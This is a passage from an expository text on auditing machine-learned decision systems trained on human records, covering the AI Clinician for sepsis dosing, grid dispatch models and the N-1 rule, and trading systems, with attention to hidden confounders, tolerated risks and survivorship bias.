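A few months before the AI Clinician appeared, Gottesman and colleagues, including three of its developers, measured how few patients had been treated as a learned policy would recommend. They used a similar model and the same database. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received the recommended treatment at every step. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. The AI Clinician's developers reduced the problem by assuming, for the evaluation, that their system would choose some other dose 1% of the time, so that no patient's weight fell to zero. But if that 1% is spread evenly over 24 other doses, a single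 mismatch still makes a patient count about 2,400 times less than a match at that step would.

The evidence that patients did best when their doses matched the advice is also weak. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual dose, and mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. They got similar curves for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive much larger doses than any of these policies usually recommended, so a large gap mainly identifies a very sick patient.

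Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published description. For one patient, their version recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on only 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, and that one patient proves nothing. They were right that the example doesn't show what the original would do. They also wrote that their system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

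The developers' main safety argument was that the system chooses among treatments doctors already use. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the action the system recommended more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, nearly a third, they had taken it 5% of the time or less.

An auditor should also check how much the advice depends on arbitrary design choices. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The resulting policies recommended the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time, and only 14% of the time with 200 states. The advice also depends on which actions are available. When the only decision was whether to put a patient on a ventilator, their model overused ventilators, because ventilation was the only extra care it could recommend for patients who needed more. Adding fluids and vasopressors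 as options removed the problem. The AI Clinician controls only fluids and vasopressors, so an auditor should look for cases where it recommends more of these for patients who need something else.

### Clinical hazard analysis

A hazard analysis lists the ways a system could hurt someone and turns each into a rule that software can check. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Their team included three of the AI Clinician's developers. Clinical experts defined four hazards, covering too little and too much of each drug.

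| Hazard | When it could occur | How often doctors did it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Average arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg | 53.7% of 29,089 decisions |
| Maximum vasopressor | Average arterial pressure above 95 | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| No fluid | Arterial pressure of 55 or less, and low pressure in the veins near the heart | 53.8% of 661 |
| Maximum fluid | Normal or high arterial pressure, with signs of fluid overload | 37.4% of 9,409 |

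The AI Clinician chose the hazardous action significantly less often than doctors in every situation except the third, where the difference could be due to chance. Over all 984,269 decisions in the data, doctors made 21,489 hazardous choices and the system made 20,079, about 7% fewer. The team then retrained the system with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous choice, which reduced the number to 18,929. The penalty was a partial concession to Jeter and colleagues, who had complained that the original reward ignored short-term dangers such as low blood pressure. The developers had answered that improving such measurements can worsen long-term survival.

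The retrained system still made 88% as many hazardous choices as the doctors. A hard limit would have blocked them all, but it would also have blocked justified exceptions. For example, doctors sometimes deliberately raise blood pressure in patients with bleeding around the brain. A practical compromise is to withhold hazardous recommendations and ask a senior doctor to decide.

Festor and colleagues concluded that the extra safety reduced performance only slightly, because the estimated value fell only from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the doctors. These values are hard to believe. On the original scale, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived and 0 would mean that half of them died, but about 19% of the patients in the training records died within 90 days. The count of hazardous choices is better evidence because it doesn't depend on estimating what would have happened to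 patients.

However, the doctors' hazard rate is an easy standard to beat in this test. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were otherwise less ill, and may have judged that those patients could tolerate it. The records don't show whether this was good medicine or a tolerated risk. Other patients were dying, and their doctors had stopped trying to raise their blood pressure. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some of these patients remained in the data, which inflated the doctors' hazard rate and distorted what the system learned.

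### How comfort care reverses the pattern

When treatment can no longer help a patient recover, doctors may switch to comfort care, which relieves symptoms without trying to prolong life. They then withdraw the vasopressor or stop raising its dose. Doctors do this most often for the sickest patients, so if nobody records the switch, sicker patients appear to need less support.

Lactate, a blood marker of shock, can illustrate this. Suppose doctors consider a higher vasopressor dose for patients with moderate and high lactate.

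| | Moderate lactate | High lactate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients in full care | 90% | 30% |
| Full-care patients who get a higher dose | 60% | 90% |
| Comfort-care patients who get a higher dose | 5% | 5% |
| All patients who get a higher dose | 54.5% | 30.5% |

The last row comes from weighting the two groups by size. At high lactate, for instance,

$$0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.05 = 0.305.$$

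As lactate rises from moderate to high, doctors raise the dose more often for full-care patients, from 60% of the time to 90%, but the rate in the log falls from 54.5% to 30.5%. If a model copies the log and displays only the most likely action, it will recommend a higher dose at moderate lactate and no increase at high lactate. A full-care patient with high lactate would then get advice suited to a dying patient.

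An auditor doesn't need a perfect record of comfort care to detect the reversal. If the share of high-lactate patients in comfort care is $c$, the share of full-care patients who got a higher dose is

$$\frac{0.305 - 0.05c}{1-c}.$$

This exceeds 60% whenever $c$ is above about 54%. If staff are confident that at least 60% of those patients were in comfort care, the auditor can conclude that doctors escalated treatment for the others, even without knowing who they were. This conclusion assumes that the 5% rate and the figures for moderate lactate are about right.

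The AI Clinician's developers tried to exclude patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment. They removed anyone who had received a vasopressor, was off it at the end of the data collection period, and died within the next 24 hours. The rule misses patients whose doctors decided never to start a vasopressor. It can also remove evidence of mistakes. Suppose doctors stop the drug in 100 patients, of whom 80 recover, 15 die in comfort care, and 5 die because the doctor stopped it too soon. If all 20 deaths meet the rule, the data will show 80 stops and no deaths, and stopping early will look safe. Treatment orders and doctors' notes are a better basis for exclusion because they don't depend on whether the patient died.

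### The counterfactual audit

An audit that measures only how well a model matches doctors can't detect this reversal, because a model that matches them well will reproduce it. Ren and Liao instead changed selected measurements in real patients' records and checked how two models' advice changed. They used the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's treatment guidelines to determine which way the advice should change.

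One model, the Medical Decision Transformer, copied doctors' doses. Its inputs included the doses doctors had already given, so it could partly predict the next dose by continuing the last one. Ren and Liao designed the other model, which received the patient's measurements but no earlier doses. It gave less weight to the most common actions and used conservative offline reinforcement learning. Both models used 24 hours of data in four-hour steps. The copying model did far better on the usual measure, average squared error, scoring 0.0098 against 0.0742.

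The audit had three tests:

- **Irrelevant changes.** The researchers added random noise to creatinine, a marker of kidney function, and left blood pressure and related measurements alone. A sound model's advice should barely move.
- **Rising lactate.** They replaced each patient's lactate with a fixed value throughout the 24 hours, and repeated this for 15 values from very low to very high. They then averaged the total treatment over all patients, combining fluid and vasopressor doses into one number. Treatment should rise with lactate.
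- **Low blood pressure in context.** They lowered blood pressure in 10 steps, first by itself, then with heart rate and lactate worsening at the same time. The vasopressor dose should rise faster in the second case, because the patient is in more danger.

| Test | Copying model | Auditors' model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average change in advice after creatinine noise | 0.060 | 0.032 |
| Correlation between lactate and treatment | −0.67 | +1.00 |
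| Extra vasopressor response when other signs worsened too | About none | Clear increase |

The lactate correlation compares rankings, so +1.00 means that treatment rose with every increase in lactate, even if only slightly. The auditors' model raised treatment by only about 10% over the whole lactate range. The copying model cut treatment by about 15% at moderate to high lactate, then partly restored it at extreme values.

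Ren and Liao repeated the creatinine and blood pressure tests on newer records without retraining the models. The copying model now recommended less vasopressor when heart rate and lactate worsened along with blood pressure than when blood pressure fell alone. Their clearest result came from the lactate test, which they didn't report for the newer records, so that result comes from one dataset. It also comes from one training run per model, the run with the lowest error out of five.

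Comfort care is a plausible cause of the copying model's behaviour, but the researchers didn't test this by removing suspected cases and retraining. They prepared their data as the AI Clinician's developers did. If that included the rule excluding patients whose treatment was withdrawn, either the rule missed many of them or something else contributed to the behaviour. The comparison also can't establish which difference between the models mattered. The auditors' model had no access to earlier doses, but its training also gave 21 times as much weight to copying decisions in which doctors gave a drug. That weighting alone could make the model more likely to recommend treatment.

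The tests also have weaknesses. Changing only lactate can create an impossible patient, with extreme lactate but otherwise healthy readings, and a model's advice for such a patient may mean little. Because the tests combine the two drugs, the results don't show which dose fell. Creatinine is a questionable choice for an irrelevant input, since it reflects kidney function, which a doctor might reasonably consider before giving fluids. Both datasets come from the same Boston hospital, and the audit compared only two models, one of them the auditors' own. It would be a stronger test if outside researchers audited several models they hadn't helped build.

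Even so, this kind of audit takes little effort, and it found a fault that didn't show up in the usual scores. Ren and Liao treat it as a way to screen for unsafe models. Passing it doesn't prove a model safe, since advice can follow guidelines and still not help patients. They suggest adapting the audit to other treatments where the correct direction of response is known. For patients with severe lung injury, for example, a large trial showed that small breaths from a ventilator save lives, so a model that recommended larger breaths as oxygen levels worsened would fail.

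### Newer systems and other patients

Ren and Liao also cite a 2025 study by Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, as evidence that models trained in intensive care run into problems in new settings. Emergency doctors often decide whether to start treatment before most test results are back, while intensive-care records mainly describe patients already being treated. A hospital that wants to use a model in a new department should therefore repeat the audit on that department's patients.

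Also in 2025, JAMA published a study that used reinforcement learning to decide when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in septic shock. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the researchers trained the system on more than 3,500 patients and tested it on nearly 11,000 others. Patients whose care matched its recommendations had significantly lower hospital mortality. The larger and more varied test is an advance, and a single question about timing is easier to check than 25 combinations of doses. But Gottesman and colleagues obtained a similar mortality result from random doses, and adjusting for recorded severity can't remove a hidden confounder.

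A good average can also hide poor advice for the patients who most need it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* estimated that another sepsis model improved on doctors' treatment by 2.97 points overall. The estimate was −1.43 in cases where the reasonable treatments varied widely, and −2.98 for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. The intervals for both estimates include zero, so the model may not have been worse than the doctors, but it did significantly worse in these cases than in simpler ones. Among patients with high severity scores, the benefit was about the same as average, so an auditor who divided patients only by severity would have missed the weakness.

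### From records to a trial

The usual order of testing exposes patients to risk only as the evidence improves. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of a study registration, describes this order for the AI Clinician.

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open | The AI Clinician |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrospective audit | Whether advice breaks known standards, and for whom | Whether the system works with live data | Several published audits |
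| Shadow mode | Whether advice is sensible for current patients | How doctors respond to it | XP1, no results found |
| Supervised use | Whether doctors use good advice and stop bad advice | Whether patients do better | XP2, no results found |
| Randomized trial | Whether patients do better | Harms too rare for the trial | Planned |

XP1 was a mild form of shadow mode. Off-duty doctors reviewed batches of current patients' data with the names removed, so the advice couldn't affect care. In XP2, the system was to run on computers beside real patients in four British intensive-care units, with 64 participants, including doctors and patients. The registry gave June 2023 as the completion date. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, retrieved in June 2026, lists the study's status as unknown and its last update as February 2023. Neither study appears to have published results. The delay isn't unusual,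 since *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a 2026 review of intensive-care medicine, found that most AI models in the field are still in development or validation.

XP2 excluded patients who weren't receiving full active care or whom doctors expected to die within 24 hours. This keeps the system from advising on comfort-care patients, but such patients in its training data can still lower the doses it recommends for people in full care.

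Supervised use relies on doctors to notice bad advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. The doctors said they would stop 29% of safe recommendations and 83% of unsafe ones, or 92% of unsafe ones if requests for a senior opinion are included. The researchers had invented the unsafe advice and made it extreme, so doctors would probably catch fewer subtle errors. The doctors looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they didn't look more at the system's explanations or the patient's chart, which might have shown what was wrong.

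In some cases doctors can improve on poor advice. *Indirect Influences* also had 228 American critical-care doctors treat difficult written cases, and a panel of five experts rated their choices. Without AI, doctors chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. With a single AI recommendation, they did so 56.3% of the time, although always following the recommendation would have scored only 31.8%. Many doctors given a poor recommendation chose a better dose close to it. The improvement over unaided doctors could be due to chance (p = 0.077), and doctors were drawn to the exact recommended dose about as strongly when it was bad as when it was good. Auditors need to test doctors and the system together, because neither one's separate score predicts the combined result.

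Only a randomized trial can show whether patients benefit. Festor and colleagues' hazard analysis cites a trial of alerts for acute kidney injury that found possible harm in some settings. A sepsis trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%. It would need more if it randomized whole hospital units, which may be necessary because doctors who learn from the system could change how they treat the comparison patients. Even if none of 6,000 patients had a particular accident, the trial would show only that the accident's rate is probably below one in 2,000.

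### What device rules ask about training data

In the US, some software that advises clinicians falls outside medical-device rules. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for its advice themselves. MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026) reports that many sepsis detection tools have operated without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In May 2026, Bayesian Health became the first company to receive FDA clearance for continuous AI monitoring for sepsis. Its tool doesn't choose doses. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers of AI devices that do need review where their data came from, how they established the correct answers, whether the data represent the intended patients, and how performance differs between groups.

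The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Developers must also look for harmful biases and gaps, and state what they assume the data measure. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices, which must already meet the EU's separate device regulation. The UK relies mainly on general device law. In 2021, its regulator and those of the US and Canada published principles that call for representative data and separate training and test data.

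None of these rules sets a test for whether the recorded treatment was right. A developer could meet the requirement for representative data by using records from every sepsis patient, including those in comfort care, and still train a model that recommends less treatment for sicker patients. The requirement for error-free data may not prevent this either, because the records would correctly state the doses patients received. A hospital considering such a system should therefore ask the developer how it identified comfort-care patients, which hazards it tested, and how the advice changes as a patient gets worse.

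## Auditing systems for grid dispatch

Because engineers can simulate power flow reliably, an auditor can test most of a dispatch system's advice before anyone acts on it. But the simulator's limits and assumptions can reflect a tolerated risk as easily as operator logs can.

### The dispatcher's task and the N-1 rule

Dispatchers balance supply and demand and keep the current in every power line below its thermal limit, above which the line overheats. If a line carries too much current, protective equipment disconnects it. Its current then moves to other lines, which may also overload, and the cascade can end in a blackout.

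Dispatchers can relieve an overloaded line by telling some power plants to produce more and others less, which is expensive because the grid company has to pay the plants' owners. They can also change how lines connect inside a substation, which costs little. The French grid has more than 30,000 breakers, so nobody can examine every combination of open and closed breakers.

Dispatchers also follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to remain safe after the loss of any one component, such as a line or a power plant. Suppose two identical lines run side by side, each with a limit of 100 units and a current of 60. Neither is overloaded, but if one fails, the other has to carry 120. To score an action $a$, engineers remove each component $k$ in turn and find the most heavily loaded line $l$ that remains:

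$$\rho^{N-1}(a)=\max_{k}\ \max_{l\neq k}\ \frac{I_l(a,k)}{I_l^{\max}}.$$

Here $I_l(a,k)$ is the current in line $l$ after the action and the failure, and $I_l^{\max}$ is the line's limit. The grid passes if the score is 1 or less. The two lines score 1.2, so they break the rule, although a log would show both running at 60% of their limit. A dispatcher who leaves them like this will nearly always see a good outcome, because lines rarely fail.

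### What the French archive could teach

Donnot and colleagues wanted to train a model to imitate the dispatchers of RTE, the company that runs the French transmission grid. They had about 485,000 snapshots from November 2011 to August 2016, covering more than 11,000 lines. Because the archive omits the reasons for switching, they couldn't tell a response to a looming overload from a routine test of a breaker. They used a simulator to ask what would have happened without each action:

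1. Take one snapshot and another from up to 24 hours later.
2. Keep the connections from the first, but use the production and consumption from the second.
3. Calculate the flows, and mark the result as unsafe if any line exceeds 95% of its thermal limit.
4. Test each substation change that dispatchers made in between, and record any that would have removed the overload by itself.

They ran this procedure on the first six months of 2012.

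| Result | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Simulated states | 1,163,940 |
| Unsafe states | 81,476 |
| Unsafe states that a single recorded change would have fixed | 17,587 |
| Distinct remedies | 3,266 |
| Lines that overloaded in at least one simulation | 2,008 |
| Overloaded lines for which the search found a remedy | 964 |

The researchers compared each snapshot with up to 26 later times, so the 81,476 unsafe states can include the same busy evening many times and are not all separate emergencies. For 78% of the unsafe states, no single change was enough. Some of these probably needed changes at several substations, which the search left out because dispatchers rarely need them for safety.

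The project assumed that dispatchers' safety decisions were optimal given what they knew, so a habit would count as a correct answer. If dispatchers always relieve a certain line by rearranging the substation they know best, the simulation will show that this works, and the change will enter the training data as a remedy. A different change that leaves more spare capacity will be missing from the data because no dispatcher made it.

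The safety test was also much simpler than N-1, which tests the loss of each line in turn and would have taken about 10,000 times as much computation, or nearly 12 billion simulations. In the example of the two lines, a dispatcher who acts while both carry 60 units is following N-1, but the simulator would discard the action because no line is above 95%. It would also accept a change that relieves one line but leaves the grid unable to survive the next failure. Discarding preventive actions may be the more serious error, because RTE's dispatchers normally work preventively, as *Design and implementation of an environment* (Lerousseau, 2018) explains.

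Donnot and colleagues had trained neural networks to approximate a simulator on two small test grids, but had not yet trained a model to imitate dispatchers. The networks had typical errors of about 1% and 2%, and ran about 80 times faster than the simulator on the smaller grid and 450 times faster on the larger one. In the live system they planned, a fast model would suggest where to act, and an accurate simulator would test every action before a dispatcher received it. If no action passed, the dispatcher would decide alone. This design is sound because the simulator can reject an unsafe suggestion whatever the model has learned, although it can't detect when a safe suggestion is needlessly expensive.

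### From logs to simulators

Lerousseau, who worked on the next stage of the project as an intern at Inria, a French research institute, gives a second reason for turning to simulators, besides the missing motives. Dispatchers often acted in anticipation of later problems, so a model would need the forecasts and production plans they had at the time. A simulator can generate unlimited new situations, and a reinforcement learning program can try out actions in it without endangering anyone.

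This approach removes the dispatchers' habits but can introduce a similar fault. Lerousseau counted a simulated grid as safe if no line was overloaded, again leaving out N-1 to save computation. A program trained under this definition would not be discouraged from running two lines at 60 units each, so its designers would have recreated a tolerated risk without using any human decisions.

Researchers at Radboud University and TenneT, the Dutch transmission company, also worked without human logs. In *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024) trained a neural network to copy two rule-based programs. They don't explain why they chose programs over people, but the choice avoids RTE's main difficulty. The purpose of a program's actions is known, and the program can supply a decision for every situation the researchers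 simulate.

One program, which the researchers call greedy, simulates every available action and picks the one that most reduces the load on the busiest line. The other picks the action with the best N-1 score. The researchers tested both programs and several versions of the copy on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. They ran one test in which nothing failed. In the other, twice a day, a random line went out of service for four hours.

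| Controller | Days completed, no failures | Days completed, random failures | Average time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No action | 59.80% | 46.57% | – |
| Greedy program | 99.73% | 81.79% | 677 ms |
| N-1 program | 100.00% | 92.39% | 4,700 ms |
| Copy alone | 96.27% | 86.33% | 0.6 ms |
| Copy with a simulator check | 98.95% | 89.62% | 11 ms |
| Copy with a check, replaced by the N-1 program when a line exceeds its limit | 99.97% | 95.17% | 93 ms |

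The copy chose the same action as the programs in only 76% of test decisions, yet it kept the grid running on 96% of days without failures. A single bad action sometimes caused the copy to fail. Simulating each action first, and doing nothing if it would overload a line and make matters worse, prevented 72% of the failed days in the first test and 24% in the second.

De Jong and colleagues left certain lines out of the N-1 program's score because losing them made the test grid almost impossible to operate. The random failures affected only six lines, all from the group that the greedy program could handle well. The 95.17% in the table therefore doesn't cover the most dangerous failures. The exclusion has a practical justification, because the score can't rank actions if they all fail the test. But an auditor who hears that a system "satisfies N-1" should ask which failures its developers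 excluded.

The copy also chose rare actions less often than the programs did. The researchers suggest that this may have helped, because common actions tend to work in many situations. But in an unusual emergency, the right action may be one the model has almost never copied.

### Giving a language model past cases

A language model can draw on old decisions without being trained on them. In *Large Language Model as An Operator*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked a model to plan the next day's voltage control for a local network with many solar panels. The planner has only hourly forecasts of total consumption and solar output, which are too coarse for an exact simulation. The system searches a library of 10 past cases, each containing the forecast, the reasoning, the actions and the resulting voltages, and includes the most similar ones in the model's instructions.

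The researchers tested it on 30 days in a simulated network with 141 nodes.

| Method | Rate of voltage violations |
| --- | --- |
| Full system | 0.139% |
| Without later revision of the cases | 4.97% |
| No control at all | 12.5% |
| Language model without past cases | 13.3% |

The language model by itself did slightly worse than leaving the equipment alone, so the quality of its advice depended heavily on the cases. An auditor can read all 10 cases, which is an advantage over a neural network trained on thousands of decisions. A bad habit in one case could still affect the advice on every day that resembles it.

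The method does not simulate the plan before it takes effect. Once the day's real consumption is known, the model revises its plan over three rounds, using a simulator to test the changes. If the best revision outperforms one of the retrieved cases, it replaces that case in the library. A bad first plan harmed nobody in the experiment because the network was simulated. In a real network, engineers should first test each plan against many past days with similar forecasts. They should also check how the system compares an old case with a new one. If it scores each plan on its own day, a plan for a mild day could replace one for a difficult day, and the library would gradually lose its most useful examples.

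### Habits in working control rooms

Grid companies are interested in using such tools. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, the company that runs most of the Texas grid, describes decision-support systems that can give operators real-time recommendations. Neither the research projects nor the market monitors' reports document a deployed system that has inherited an unsafe dispatch habit. The danger is an inference from how these systems learn and from the habits they could pick up from the logs.

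Market monitors, who review how grid companies run electricity markets, have measured some of those habits. In California, operators can adjust the demand forecast that the market software uses. According to California ISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), they do this to correct for errors in how the software represents the grid and to keep some generation free to respond quickly. Between 6 and 7 pm in 2025, they added an average of about 1,400 MW in the market that runs every 15 minutes, but only 430 MW in the one that runs every five. The larger adjustments helped raise evening prices in the 15-minute market. Adjustments began growing sharply in 2017, and by 2025 California used them far more than its neighbours did, although the evening figure had fallen by about 400 MW from its recent peak.

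Some of the gap between the two figures may come from better information closer to the time. Some of it is a safety margin entered as if it were expected demand. A model trained to predict the operators' adjustment would learn both together. If developers then improved the forecast, the model would keep correcting for an error they had already removed.

Operators at MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, make a similar adjustment called the load offset. Milton (2025), in *IMM Quarterly Report*, reports that on 10 March 2025 a problem with wind and solar forecasting left the software short of generation that could increase quickly. Offsets that reflected the true situation would have pushed the price to $3,500 per megawatt-hour for 20 minutes. The operators chose lower ones, which cut the price by about $3,000 and had a market impact of $71 million. MISO agreed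 that its choice was not ideal. High prices reward plants for being available when the grid is short, though customers may welcome lower ones. A model that copied these offsets could learn to hide shortages, and rewarding a model for low prices would encourage this.

MISO's operators also lower the limits of power lines by hand. Potomac Economics' *2024 State of the Market Report for the MISO Electricity Markets* (2025) counts 4,937 such reductions in 2024, up from 3,757 a year earlier, and estimates their cost at $144 million. Operators usually have a sound reason, which is to leave room for current that the software doesn't model, but in other cases the reductions were inefficient.

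An operator's adjustment may be prudent, costly or both, and an auditor can't tell which from its size alone, and often can't tell from the log either. Potomac Economics reported that MISO's staff carefully recorded the reason for starting a power plant by hand, because that reason determines who pays, but entered offsets and changes to line limits in a free-text field that they filled in inconsistently. Logging has since improved, but in older records an auditor will find the best explanations for decisions that affected who paid.

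### How a tolerated risk ends

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The two countries' joint investigation found that three high-voltage lines in Ohio had failed early in the sequence after touching trees that the utility had allowed to grow too close. Each line was carrying less current than its emergency rating. A log of line currents would not have shown the danger from the trees, and a simulator would have classed the same flows as safe because they were below the lines' limits.

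A smaller event shows how a risk can persist after someone has pointed it out. MISO's software assumes that power plants follow their instructions. Plants that don't follow them face no penalty until they have deviated for four intervals in a row (about 20 minutes), and Potomac Economics warns that the current in a line can then substantially exceed the line's limit. On 25 May 2025, a major line failed in Louisiana while more than 2 GW of generation was offline for planned work and another 4 GW had broken down. MISO told plants to raise their output into their emergency range, and several didn't. Utilities had to cut off 600 MW of demand in and around New Orleans. Milton attributes the event to an unlikely combination of outages and recommends penalties for plants that don't respond in an emergency. It is unknown whether full compliance would have prevented the cuts. However, a system trained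 on ordinary days would have been unlikely to learn to plan for plants that ignore its instructions.

### The audit

The basic test is to simulate every proposed action before a dispatcher acts on it. The auditor should check where the simulator's limits come from. Most transmission owners in MISO's area use limits that don't change with the weather, although a line can carry more power when the air is cold, so a simulator that uses those limits will reject some safe actions in winter. Potomac Economics estimates that adjusting limits for temperature and using emergency ratings would have saved $232 million in 2024. The simulator should also test what happens if a power plant responds late or not at all. Inspectors have to check the trees near the lines.

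The simulator should then remove each component in turn. This takes about 10,000 simulations for one proposed action, which is a lot, but far fewer than the 12 billion that RTE's historical search would have needed. A neural network can do a first pass, but the accurate simulator should recheck every close result, since even a 2% error matters for a line at 99% of its limit. Developers should justify in writing any failure they leave out, and dispatchers should know which failures those are.

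Next, the auditor replays rare emergencies. For each one, engineers restore the state of the grid, hide later data from the system and let it choose a response. They have to simulate what follows, because the recorded outcome depends on what the dispatchers did. Good candidates include the Louisiana event and 14–15 March 2025 in California, when unusually low solar output contributed to daytime adjustments of 2,500 MW or more. Such days are few, so engineers should also vary each case, such as by removing another line or delaying a plant's response. Some cases should have no safe remedy, to check that the system returns the decision to the dispatcher.

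Comparison with an optimiser, a program that searches for the cheapest safe action, can expose costly habits. Donnot and colleagues express the dispatcher's task in this form:

$$\min_{x,\tau}\ R(x)+T(\tau)\quad\text{subject to the grid being secure},$$

where $R(x)$ is the cost of changing production and $T(\tau)$ the cost of changing connections. The auditor calculates this minimum for a sample of situations and compares it with the cost of the system's choice and of the dispatcher's. If both cost more than the minimum in the same way, the system has probably copied a habit. The optimiser may lack something the dispatchers know, so a large difference is a reason to ask them.

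Safety margins need particular care in this comparison. Suppose operators add 1,000 MW to the forecast on each of 100 evenings that look alike beforehand. The grid turns out to need 300 MW on 95 of those evenings and 900 MW on the other five. A model that copies the operators keeps 700 MW more than necessary on most evenings. A model that minimises squared error recommends the average need, 330 MW, and leaves the grid 570 MW short on the five high-need evenings. The right margin depends on the cost of a shortage, which someone has to decide openly.

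A counterfactual audit can test whether a system has learned to avoid high prices. The auditor gives the system the same grid conditions twice, changing only the expected price. A load offset should correct for supply and demand, so it should be the same both times.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's main grids, requires transmission operators to assess the grid at least every 30 minutes, both as it is and as it would be after a possible failure. A system that proposes an action every five minutes could make six proposals between assessments, so each proposal needs its own N-1 check. The grid company should log the proposal, the result of the check, what the dispatcher did and why. MISO's dispatchers reject many recommendations from software that advises which plants to start, and Potomac Economics has urged MISO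 to record their reasons.

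## Auditing trading systems

An auditor of a trading system has to work with less reliable simulations than an auditor of a grid dispatch system. Engineers can calculate how current will respond when a breaker opens, but nobody can reliably calculate how other traders will respond to an order. The trading auditor also has to work with logs that omit many of the failures.

### What an order and execution log leaves out

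A trading desk's log records the orders it sent and the trades that followed, but not how the market would have responded to different orders. Buying tends to push a price up and selling to push it down, an effect called market impact, so a different order would have led to different prices.

Suppose a log contains orders for 1,000 shares, each of which moved the price by about 1 cent. A new rule, tested on the recorded prices, earns 3 cents a share before price impact, and the firm plans to use it for orders of 100,000 shares. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, cite research showing that impact usually grows less than proportionally with trade size. If it grows with the square root, the larger order moves the price by about 10 cents. If the buyer pays half of that on average, the 3-cent gain becomes a loss of about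 2 cents a share.

Orders can affect the market even if they never lead to a trade. A limit order offers to buy or sell at a stated price and waits in a list called the order book until someone accepts it or the trader cancels it. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) used Nasdaq data from April 2023 to measure how the rest of the market behaves as this list changes. When the best offers to buy Apple shares covered more than twice as many shares as the best offers to sell, orders for immediate purchase arrived almost nine times as often as when the imbalance was reversed.

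To estimate how often a limit order would trade, Cartea and colleagues added imaginary one-share orders to the back of the queue and checked whether the recorded trades would have reached them. The method works for orders too small for anyone to notice. It can't show how the market would have responded to a large order, because the traders in the log never had a chance to react to it.

Financial records also have survivorship bias. Firms may not keep the logs of desks they closed, failed funds drop out of databases, and lists of current shares omit delisted companies.

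| Desks | Number | Return | Total gain or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Still open | 90 | +8% | +$72 million |
| Closed after heavy losses | 10 | −80% | −$80 million |
| All | 100 | −0.8% | −$8 million |

If the firm trains a system only on the desks that are still open, a losing rule appears to earn 8% a year.

### Language-model traders over longer periods

Recent tests of trading systems built on language models show how much a good record can depend on the choice of shares and dates. These systems read news and prices and decide each day whether to buy, hold or sell. They didn't learn from traders' logs, but any test on past prices can have the same weaknesses.

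Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* that earlier tests covered as little as three months and three shares. One system, FinMem, reportedly gained 61.8% on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023, while buying and holding the shares lost 20.5%. When the researchers reran FinMem with two versions of GPT-4o, it gained 19.9% with one and 5.3% with the other.

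They then built FINSABER, a testing framework that covers up to 20 years and includes delisted shares. The table gives average annual returns for FinMem and a similar system, FinAgent.

| Shares tested | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla | 37.8% | 42.2% | 59.8% |
| Netflix | 23.9% | 12.6% | 16.8% |
| Random selections from the market | 6.7% | −0.1% | 4.5% |
| Selections of recent winners | 9.9% | 3.6% | 14.0% |

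Both systems beat buy and hold on Tesla, one of the well-known winners that earlier studies had favoured, but not on random selections. FinAgent also earned more on recent winners, though buy and hold had better risk-adjusted returns there. Li and colleagues found that the systems were too cautious when markets rose and took heavy losses when they fell. The language models' training data may also have covered part of the test period, which would inflate their results even if later news were withheld from their inputs.

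### Copying traders' misconduct and hidden risks

A system trained on traders' decisions can copy conduct that broke the rules. One example is spoofing, or placing an order to mislead other traders while intending to cancel it. A trader who wants to buy might place a large order to sell. Others take it as a sign that the price will fall and rush to sell. The trader then buys from them and cancels the large order. The log shows an order, a purchase and a cancellation, which are all ordinary events.

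Training only on the most profitable traders could make the problem worse. Cartea and colleagues cite a study of Korea Exchange data in which spoofers earned substantial extra profits.

Choosing traders by their results can also select for hidden risk. Suppose the 100 desks in the earlier example sell options that pay out in a crash, earning steady income until one comes. If a tenth of the remaining desks fail each year, about 59 will still be open after five years, each with an unbroken record of 8% gains. A developer looking for the best traders to copy would choose these desks, and the model would learn to sell more options.

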